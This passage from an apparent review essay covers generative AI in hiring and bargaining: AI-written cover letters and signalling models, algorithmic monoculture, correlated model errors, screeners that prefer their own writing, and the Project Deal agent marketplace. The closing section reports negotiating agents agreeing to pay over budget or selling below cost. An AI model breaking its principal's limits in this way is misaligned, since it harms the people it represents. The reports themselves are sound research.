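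Employers also gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when deciding whom to contact. The share of jobs they filled, the share that workers completed, and wages all stayed about the same. These results don't necessarily contradict Galdin and Silbert, whose model predicts lower wages and slightly fewer hires, because the tool only weakened the signal and Cui and colleagues followed the market for only about five months after the launch. A steady share of filled jobs also doesn't show that the same people got them. Reputation is a poor substitute for a good proposal if profiles explain only 3% of the differences in ability.

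Employers cannot use reputation to judge newcomers, who have none yet. Cui and colleagues therefore expect the loss of information to do more harm in markets such as first jobs and university admissions, where past reviews are scarce or missing. Freelancer.com limits how many applications each worker can send in a month, so the tool could not cause the surge in applications that other employers report. The researchers also cannot attribute the whole fall in the value of tailoring to the tool, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier.

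It is less clear whether the tool helped its users. The researchers estimated that access raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, but this estimate was not robust to their checks on whether users and non-users would have followed the same trend without the tool.

### Cover letters for a first job

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) tested cover letters for ordinary full-time jobs, which give applicants more room to describe their motives. They recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities who were close to graduating and looking for work. Each student had an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at one of four companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5, after a short lesson on prompting it. Recruiters from the companies then graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

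ChatGPT improved the letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained the most. But recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used it. They cared most about motivation and clarity, and ChatGPT improved neither. It mainly improved standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion, even though students repeatedly asked it for help with their motivation. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39%, but its longer words made the letters harder to read.

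The result about motivation may not hold for later models, which write much better than ChatGPT 3.5, the best free version in spring 2024. With only 137 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on interviews. The finding that weaker applicants gain more is easier to trust, because it matches what happened on Freelancer.com.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Those who had to guess which letters involved a language model did no better than chance. When the researchers told recruiters which letters these were, average grades didn't change, but recruiters graded the best human-written letters higher and were more likely to invite their writers to an interview. Strong writers would therefore benefit if they could prove that they had worked alone, but normally they can't. Abbas Nejad and colleagues used these results to calibrate a model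 of the job market, in which AI-written letters reduced efficiency by up to 0.8%. That is close to Galdin and Silbert's 1%, though the two models are quite different.

### When help with writing makes applicants easier to judge

Good writing can also help a reader see what an applicant has done. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, some of whom were given software that suggested corrections to their resumes. Their resumes had fewer errors and were easier to read. Employers hired these jobseekers 8% more often and, Wiles and colleagues report, at 10% higher wages. There was no evidence that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired, as they should have been if the software had merely disguised weak workers as strong ones.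 Wiles and colleagues suggest that clear writing helps employers recognise ability without itself being a sign of ability.

This is good evidence that help with writing doesn't always destroy information, but it is weaker evidence about language models. As Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out, the experiment took place in 2021, the resumes were only about 70 words long, and most of the jobseekers were not native English speakers. The software corrected what people had written and could not invent a convincing interest in a particular job. Correcting errors in a list of past jobs makes the facts easier to see, but a tailored letter was useful to employers because it took effort to write.

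Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, give a more general account. In their model, the quality of a pitch is

s = a + e + G·b + ε

where a is effort, e is expertise, b is how much AI improves this person's pitch, and ε is luck. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. What matters most is the *covariance* of e and b, which is positive if experts tend to gain more from AI and negative if they tend to gain less. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 6 without help and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 to the expert's score and 3 to the novice's, both score 7 and the employer can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the scores are 9 and 5, and the difference is clearer than before.

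Some people are better at using AI than others, and if that skill is unrelated to expertise, it makes the scores harder to interpret. Screening becomes more accurate if AI gives experts a large enough advantage to outweigh this effect, but a slight advantage is not enough. In theory, screening also improves if AI helps novices so much more than experts that novices write better pitches, since employers could then look for the worse pitches. Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

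The researchers tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or new businesses. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. A group of 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. Writers' access to ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4–9% and their demand for more expensive information, such as background checks, by 6–9%. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and the judges became more accurate. The researchers suggest that knowing a field's vocabulary helps people use such a tool effectively in a language they speak less well.

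Unlike in real hiring, the judges in the experiment knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT version was always a second attempt, so some of its improvement could have come from the extra time. Still, the finding that the effect depends on who is applying is consistent with the other evidence. Wiles and colleagues' jobseekers were mostly not native English speakers, while the Dutch students had all studied in English. The readers in all these experiments were people, and a model that screens applications may favor certain models' prose.

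### When employers get the tool

Applicants also look for signals from employers, and a carefully written job post used to be some evidence that an employer really intended to hire. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) offered randomly selected employers on an online labour market an AI-written first draft of their job post. They did not offer jobseekers a tool.

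Employers offered AI help with writing job posts spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches did not rise. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI-assisted posts were more generic and less informative. Jobseekers wasted time on these posts, and Wiles and Horton estimate that the losses per post were six times as large as the time employers saved. This is the best evidence that a tool can save time for everyone who uses it and still make the market worse by wasting the time of people on the other side.

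In an article from MIT Sloan, Wiles suggests charging employers a small amount, perhaps 10 cents or a dollar, to use AI for a job post. A flat fee can work here because a serious employer expects to gain more from posting than one who is only looking around. A flat fee would not separate strong workers from weak ones in the wage example, because both gain 10 from being seen as strong, and a fee high enough to deter the weak would also deter the strong.

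### When applicants buy their polish

So far AI has only made applications cheaper. But a company sells the AI, and its price affects what employers can learn. Suppose strong workers still write their own applications at a cost of 4, and weak workers can buy equally good ones written by AI. If an AI application costs more than 10, no weak worker buys one, because passing as strong is worth only 10. If it costs less than 5, they all buy one, because even the pooled wage of 15 leaves them with more than the 10 they would get otherwise.

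At prices between 5 and 10, pooling is partial. At a price of 6, two-thirds of the weak workers buy. There are then two weak applicants for every three strong ones, so the average applicant produces (3 × 20 + 2 × 10)/5 = 16, and employers pay 16. A weak worker who buys keeps 16 − 6 = 10, the same as one who doesn't, so nobody has a reason to switch. Strong workers keep 12 instead of 16. Weak workers are no better off than before AI, because their whole wage gain goes to the provider.

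Strong workers might respond by submitting more than the standard application. Suppose AI sells for 5 per application, and applicants can submit as much material as they like. Weak workers will pay up to 10 to pass as strong, so strong workers must submit two applications' worth to deter them. Writing that much by hand costs a strong worker 8 and leaves 12. If the price falls to 0.5, deterring weak workers takes 20 applications' worth, and strong workers would buy the material too. Employers can tell the two groups apart again, but strong workers gain nothing from it, because the material costs them 10 and leaves them 10, the same as weak workers get.

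In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model this kind of escalation in early careers, when work both shows a person's ability and builds skill. Workers can buy AI output ("tokens") and pass it off as their own. If they can't also sell their own work on the side, there is always a separating equilibrium, in which employers still learn everyone's ability. Purchases by less able workers raise the standard that more able workers must meet. The most able buy nothing and, unless tokens are very cheap, work harder than they did before AI. As the price approaches zero, all effort stops, and in the separating equilibrium the most able workers end up no better off than the least able.

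Who gains from AI depends on whether the work is useful in itself. When it isn't, as with an exam essay, no worker gains from access to AI in this separating equilibrium, and any overall benefit goes to the AI industry. A cover letter is similar, since an employer has no use for it after the hiring decision. When the work is useful in itself, as with songs or computer code, sufficiently cheap AI can leave everyone better off.

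The result changes if workers can also sell their output. Once AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work, and they put too little effort into building skill. Cetemen and Ozdenoren find that taxing tokens, or paying only for work that is provably human, can help or hurt depending on the market.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, asks what kind of tool an AI provider would choose to sell, and at what price. In the model, applicants of high or low ability can submit written work, which AI can help with, and evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. The employer has limited time for trials. AI saves low-ability applicants more effort, so over some range of quality, a low-ability applicant with AI can improve an application with less effort than a high-ability applicant working by hand. To stand out, the high-ability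 applicant may have to go far beyond that range.

Complete pooling, in which all low-ability applicants imitate high-ability ones, can last when standing out would take high-ability applicants more effort than it is worth, but imitation is still worth the effort for low-ability applicants. Everyone must also have done as much of the work trial as the employer allows, because otherwise a high-ability applicant could stand out by doing a little more. In partial pooling, only some low-ability applicants imitate high-ability ones, and the rest send a basic application, which reveals their low ability. A longer trial can end complete pooling but leave partial pooling in place, so an employer who sees some basic applications can't conclude that all the better ones come from high-ability applicants.

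In pooling, where applications don't reveal ability, low-ability applicants buy the AI and high-ability applicants write for themselves. When applications do reveal ability, a profitable provider sells to high-ability applicants instead. A monopolist can therefore earn more by choosing a tool and a price that keep employers from learning applicants' ability. It may even charge less for use than it spends on computing and make its money from membership fees.

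Competition among AI providers can restore the information. Vaccari finds that if several providers offer the same finished technology, there is an equilibrium in which they charge only the cost of computing and employers learn every applicant's ability. Cheap AI caused pooling in the wage example, but Vaccari assumes that able applicants need less effort to edit and check what the AI writes, so they keep an advantage when everyone uses it. That assumption seems doubtful for cover letters that people send within a minute of clicking a button, but it is more plausible for a long piece of technical work. Qiu and colleagues similarly conclude that a task stays informative only while enough of it depends on a person's own expertise.

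Competition between providers may not last either. If a second provider couldn't recover its development costs, one provider would have the market to itself and might prefer pooling. Full information can also burden strong applicants. When a better tool makes imitation easier, they have to produce more to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh what the tool saves them. The provider profits because these applicants buy more AI.

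Employers can ask for more evidence that AI can't produce, or offer applicants a choice of routes, as *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) proposes. But in Vaccari's model the provider responds to what employers do. A higher verification minimum can lead it to stop serving high-ability applicants and sell to low-ability ones instead, and employers may then learn less than before.

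## The view that shared models spread the same errors across a market

When one employer misjudges a good application, the applicant can try another, but this helps less if both employers use the same model. In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely similar ones. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if every field holds the same crop.

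Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screener and so make the same errors, the chance is 20%. She gets two wrong rejections on average in both cases, so someone who checked the employers one at a time would not notice the difference.

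Real cases fall between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers using online games. Its models date from 2018 to 2022 and are not language models. They scored about 4 million applications and advised against 42% of them on average. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. If the decisions had been independent and each made at the average rate, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000. The paper's own comparison uses each position's actual rejection rate, and it also shows more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

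Some of the excess may not be error, since good screeners will agree in rejecting weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and blanket rejections were about as common as chance predicts. But those researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the pymetrics excess came from shared errors. Some shared errors probably arose because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a single bad session could count against someone at every employer.

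The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 models. However, applicants had to try about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 positions would have been enough.

### Why firms adopt an algorithm that gives them worse hires

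Shared errors hurt employers too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. One candidate is worth 100 to either firm, and the other two are worth nothing. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm available to both firms ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so neither hires her 15% of the time.

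If both firms use their own evaluators, the first firm misses her 40% of the time. The second firm's evaluator then compares her with the one remaining candidate and ranks her higher 70% of the time. This is the 60% of cases where it ranks her first of all the candidates, plus half of the 20% where it ranks her second, because the first firm may already have taken the candidate ranked above her. Both firms miss her only 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of the time. Each cell gives the first firm's average payoff and then the second's.

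| | Firm 2 uses its own evaluator | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its own evaluator** | 44, 44 | 40.5, 50.5 |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 50.5, 40.5 | 42.5, 42.5 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each gets 42.5 instead of the 44 it would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in which both sides of a market buy stronger agents.

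Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. A committee filling two posts would then do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh after its first hire than to hire its runner-up. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

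The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well using the algorithm or its own evaluator. When both firms use the algorithm, each therefore gets what it would have got with its own evaluator against a rival using the algorithm. By the second condition, that is less than each got before the algorithm existed, when both used their own evaluators. Both firms would strictly prefer to use a slightly more accurate algorithm, and it would still leave them worse off than before.

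The losses in the worked cases are small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, firms do about 4% worse with the shared algorithm, and in another, with three firms, the average hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A much better algorithm removes the problem. If the one in the table ranked the good candidate last only 10% of the time, the firms would miss her less often than they do with their own evaluators. In some cases, sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps the firm that hires second.

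Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the damage is limited. With any number of firms and sources of advice, firms in equilibrium together get at least half the best achievable total. When a firm's turn comes in equilibrium, another firm may already have hired some of the people it would hire in the best outcome. If the people already hired in this way account for at least half the best total, the firms together already have that half. If they account for less, more than half is still available, and each firm could expect at least its share of that by switching to the source it would use in the best outcome. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

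The limit applies only if rankings order any two candidates correctly more often than not, and if no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when a hire can cost more than they produce, a shared algorithm can turn a total gain into a total loss.

### Who gets the jobs

With only two firms, applicants have little choice. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study a market with many firms, where applicants choose between offers. Each applicant has a true value v that all firms care about, but a firm sees only an estimate, v + X, where X is random error. Every firm sees the same estimate if they share an algorithm, while with separate evaluators firm f sees v + X_f, and the errors are independent across firms. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants' preferences between firms are random. The market ends in a stable matching, based on the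 firms' estimates and the applicants' real preferences.

A stable matching in this model works as if each firm set a minimum score and each applicant joined their favourite among the firms whose minimum they met. All firms end up with the same minimum, P, at the level that exactly fills the jobs. With a shared algorithm, an applicant gets a job if v + X > P. Anyone who meets the minimum at one firm meets it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. With separate evaluators, an applicant gets a job if their highest score is above P. Each applicant has many chances at a high score, so P must be higher than with a shared algorithm to keep the number of hires the same.

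One of Peng and Garg's settings has 25 firms and half as many jobs as applicants. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors from −0.5 to 0.5. The minimum score is 0.5 with a shared algorithm and about 0.96 with separate evaluators. The table shows the effect on a strong applicant and a weak one.

| True value | Method | First choice | Another firm | No job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Shared algorithm | 70% | 0% | 30% |
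| 0.7 | Separate evaluators | 24% | 76% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | Shared algorithm | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.3 | Separate evaluators | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With enough firms, separate evaluators therefore sort applicants almost perfectly, although each makes large errors and they share no information. Nearly everyone gets about the same amount of luck in their best score, so the difference between two people's best scores is close to the difference in their true values. This requires extreme errors to be rare enough that the upper tail of the error distribution is thinner than exponential. Under these conditions, separate evaluators select better people than a shared algorithm, even one that is much more accurate than any of them.

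Applicants as a group do better with the shared algorithm, measured by how highly they rank the firm they join. The strong applicant in the table would prefer separate evaluators if they are cautious, but the shared algorithm if they badly want one particular job.

A shared algorithm also removes the reason to send out dozens of applications, because each one gets the same score. With separate evaluators, every application is another chance, so a weaker applicant who applies everywhere can take a job from a stronger one who applies to only a few firms. This is an advantage of monoculture in a market already congested with applications.

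Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use Peng and Garg's result against the common complaint that monoculture shuts more people out of work. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether employers share an algorithm or decide independently. The calculation with ten employers suggests otherwise because it leaves out the number of jobs. If independent employers approved more people than they had room for, they would have to raise their standards.

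Hedden and Raghavan are right about the number of people left out, but the table shows that they are different people, and that more of them are good. Hedden and Raghavan accept this objection about lost information and suggest combining many algorithms into one that every firm uses, though they are unsure whether this is practical. They also count only a single round of hiring. Someone rejected by separate evaluators may be luckier next year, but an unchanged algorithm will repeat its mistake if it sees the same resume.

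### Different models, similar mistakes

Peng and Garg's result depends on errors being fully independent, which employers may not get by buying different language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models that answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly. In a second set of 349 models, with more options to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

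Random choice is a weak baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would presumably also agree more than a third of the time. The researchers therefore also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, and measured each model's error as the gap between its rating and a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean they always moved together. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because a mistake by the human rater counts as an error shared by all the models.

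Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but adding firms with different models widened access much less than adding firms that ranked applicants independently would have.

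When the researchers matched applicants to a fixed number of jobs, the results agreed with Peng and Garg's predictions. When all firms used one model, applicants came closest to their first choices and firms hired the fewest of the best applicants. Sending 30 applications instead of one then made a match only about twice as likely, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

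However, the firms did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix, but their better accuracy more than made up for the lost diversity. This is the best argument against worrying much about how monoculture affects employers, at least while models are still improving.

Newer models don't seem to have become more independent of one another. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents built on models such as DeepSeek V4 and found that mixing models from different families did not remove their shared blind spots. In a hiring test, four agents scored the same resumes over several rounds and read each other's reasons. When the researchers told one agent to favour stereotypical hires, the others became biased too, and stayed biased after that agent was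 removed. An employer that has several models discuss each applicant may therefore get less protection from bias than one that averages their separate scores.

### When the screener also writes resumes

The errors described so far do not depend on how applicants write. But applicants also use language models, sometimes the same ones that screen them, and a model can show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate text it wrote above equally good text from another source.

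*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for each resume, based on the rest of its text. Each model then compared its summary with the original, without seeing the rest of the resume, and picked the better one.

Xu and colleagues measured bias as the difference between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the other, after adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary. For the larger models, the bias against human writing was 67% to 82%. GPT-4o had the highest bias, which means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and an equally good human one 9% of the time. The adjustment can't capture everything that makes writing good, so the researchers also asked people to compare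 the summaries. The three models tested this way consistently chose their own summaries even when people preferred the human ones.

Bias against other models was much weaker. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over Llama 3.3's, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers used people's judgements to measure quality. Most of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference for AI writing in general.

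In a simulation covering 24 occupations, Xu and colleagues took five candidates at a time and entered each one twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by a model. The same model then shortlisted four of the ten resumes. It was 23% to 60% more likely to shortlist resumes with its own summaries, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The alternative was always a human-written summary, so an applicant who used a different model might have gained nearly as much.

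Simple changes reduced the bias. Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut Llama 3.3's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Letting two small models with little self-preference vote alongside GPT-4o cut the bias to 30%. But a majority of weak models may be worse at judging applicants, so an employer would have to check that reducing the bias didn't introduce other errors.

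### Eleven writers and nine evaluators

If most applicants use AI, differences between models matter more than the difference between AI and human writing. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models each write a cover letter for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of these models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV, the letter or both. They scored everything four times, producing 414,000 evaluations.

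When evaluators saw only the letter, they largely agreed about which models wrote the best letters. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 and 0.44 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it.

A few features of style explained most of this. All nine evaluators gave higher ratings to letters that closely matched the content of the job advertisement, and this counted for nearly three times as much as readability, the next most important feature. They also rated letters higher for length, longer words and an assertive tone, and lower for being broken into many paragraphs. GPT-4o-mini did well because it followed the advertisement more closely than any other writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost points because its letters were the hardest to read.

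Once the researchers accounted for such features of the text, knowing which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more about its score. Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own writing. Both explanations may be partly right, because a model can recognise its own writing only by features of the text.

When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini's became a slight disadvantage. Without the CV, the letter is the only evidence of whether a candidate suits the job, so a candidate whose letter echoes the advertisement looks suitable. The CV shows the candidate's actual experience, which then decides most of the score. Evaluators who saw the CV also rewarded letters for matching it, as strongly as for matching the advertisement, which probably explains why GPT-4o-mini lost its advantage.

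The advantage didn't shrink for every evaluator. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from the most biased evaluator to the most neutral when it saw the CV, while DeepSeek V3.2 became much more biased, as measured by how consistently each one ranked some writers above others. Some self-preference also remained. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't favor its own.

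Pagan and colleagues tested whether this could change who gets an interview. They ranked each job's 50 candidates by CV alone, gave letters by one writer to the top 25 and letters by another to the bottom 25, and counted how many of the top 25 dropped out of the top half. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates had letters by Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones had letters by DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed an extra 7.3% of the stronger candidates, or 1.8 out of 25, out of the top half compared with giving everyone Llama letters.

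That is an average across evaluators, and it is an upper end because no real job would have all its strong applicants using the worst writer and all its weaker ones using one of the best. Even when everyone used the same writer, about 8% of the top 25 dropped out. For individual evaluators, up to 3.2 of the 25 were displaced in some combinations. The people at risk are those who use small models on their own computers. The researchers take them to represent applicants who can't pay for a subscription, but many such applicants would more likely use a free version of a commercial chatbot, so the effect on poorer applicants may be smaller than in the study.

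### If everyone switches to the favoured writer

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Pagan and colleagues model what applicants would do once they learned which writer the screeners favour, but the incentives resemble those in the choice between an ordinary and a stronger agent. When Pagan and colleagues compared letters head to head with the CV included, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash won 56% of the time on average. An applicant gains by switching to the favoured writer whatever the others do, but once everyone has switched, the gains cancel and applicants are still paying for the tool.

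Among people who switch, the bias disappears and their prose becomes more alike. Pagan and colleagues' control condition approximates this situation. All candidates had the same writer, so the choice of writer could not favour one candidate over another, but the letters still moved 7.6% to 9.5% of the stronger candidates out of the top half, depending on the writer.

Letters written in similar prose can still show differences between candidates. Evaluators who saw only the letters agreed with each other about who was stronger almost as closely as those who saw only the CVs, because the letters included facts from the CVs. Agreement between models with correlated errors doesn't prove that they were right, but it does show that they could still distinguish candidates by their letters. Uniform letters do lose the information that the applicant's own effort would have revealed.

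Applicants will converge on one writer only if screeners favour the same one. When evaluators saw the CV, the average correlation between their rankings of the writers was only 0.27, so an applicant who doesn't know which model an employer uses has little reason to prefer one writer to another. If most employers used the same screener, applicants would know which model to write for and would converge on the writer it favoured. Xu and colleagues warn of a similar "lock-in", in which the dominant model's style becomes entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring.

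People who keep writing their own letters lose the most from this. While few applicants use the model that the screener favours, people who write their own compete mainly with each other. Once everyone else has switched, a person who still writes their own is at a disadvantage against every other applicant, at every employer that uses the same screener.

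## The view that stronger agents win at the expense of weaker ones

In the delegation game, a stronger agent moved the price by 8 in its principal's favour, but that number was made up for the example. Project Deal, the office marketplace where agents closed sales by themselves, measured the shift with real goods. It is the best evidence that people with better agents gain at the expense of people with worse ones, because participants were randomly assigned their agents.

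### Project Deal

Sixty-nine employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office took part in December 2025. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Everyone had $100 to spend and received their balance after all sales and purchases as a gift card. For a week the agents advertised goods, made offers and agreed deals on the company's messaging system.

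Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants carried out the deals from only one copy, bringing in the goods and exchanging them. They didn't learn which copy it was, or how the four differed, until they had answered a survey. That copy used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals, from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000.

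The table compares Opus with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
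| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

Any difference in price is a gain for one side and an equal loss for the other. In the most striking case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

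Expensive items pull up the $2.68 average, so the typical effect was smaller. It is fairer to compare that average with the average price of $20.05, which makes the gain about 13%, than with the median price of $12, which makes it 22%. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of that $5.55 gap. The rest must come from something else, such as different goods. Anthropic also warns that its estimates use only completed deals. If Opus was better at finding promising opportunities, the estimates may overstate how much better it bargained.

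The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and they traded with colleagues using money they had been given. One told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Gaps might be larger in a market of strangers, because agents would have more reason to press an advantage, or smaller, because people would set stricter limits when spending their own money.

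### Losses that nobody noticed

After the trading, participants rated how fair each deal was, from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. They also ranked the four sets of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

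Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were worse off. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear. The split was 17 to 11, which is about what one would expect from a modest real preference for Opus. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant.

Still, such losses could easily go unnoticed. Someone who would have paid $80 for a bike is happy to get it for $65 and has no reason to think that $38 was possible. These participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, while a real customer would see only one. That weakens the usual remedy for a bad product, which is that dissatisfied customers leave. But not every customer has to notice a loss if somebody tests agents and publishes the results, as consumer magazines do with washing machines.

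### When a strong agent meets a weak one

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested nine models on 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which a language model had estimated. The buyer's agent had a budget that ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The two agents could talk for up to 30 rounds.

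The researchers measured the cost of a mismatch by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. The table shows two of the three weaker models.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
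| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Sellers who used one of the three weaker models earned 9.5% less on average, while buyers who used one paid up to about 2% more. The retail price probably explains much of the difference. Two strong agents settled only 6.1% below it, so a buyer whose agent won no discount would have paid only about 6.5% more, whereas a seller with a weak agent could lose much more.

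These percentages are also shares of the price, so they understate the effect on a seller's profit. If a good costs the seller 80 and would have sold for 94, a price 9.5% lower is about 85, and the profit falls from 14 to 5. However, the 39 negotiations exclude every case in which any of the pairings failed to agree. The average payment in these negotiations was more than $1.4 million, so expensive real estate must dominate the changes in the last column.

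Bargaining strength involved both getting a good price and closing the deal. OpenAI's o3 got some of the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than most. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but completed too few sales to earn much in total. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per sale with the number of sales and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. A seller who wanted the most total profit would therefore choose the wrong agent by looking only at the prices of completed sales.

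Some agents broke their principals' limits. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. Qwen2.5-7B also sold below cost in 7.9% of cases. Zhu and colleagues found no broken budgets when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the danger of overspending falls on buyers with smaller budgets. Better bargainers were not always safer, since o3 broke its budget in 2.7% of cases and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini in only 0.4%. The lowest budgets were below the seller's cost, so the only correct result was no deal. Ordinary shoppers would presumably face that situation less often. A payment system that refuses anything over the limit would also prevent most of the harm.

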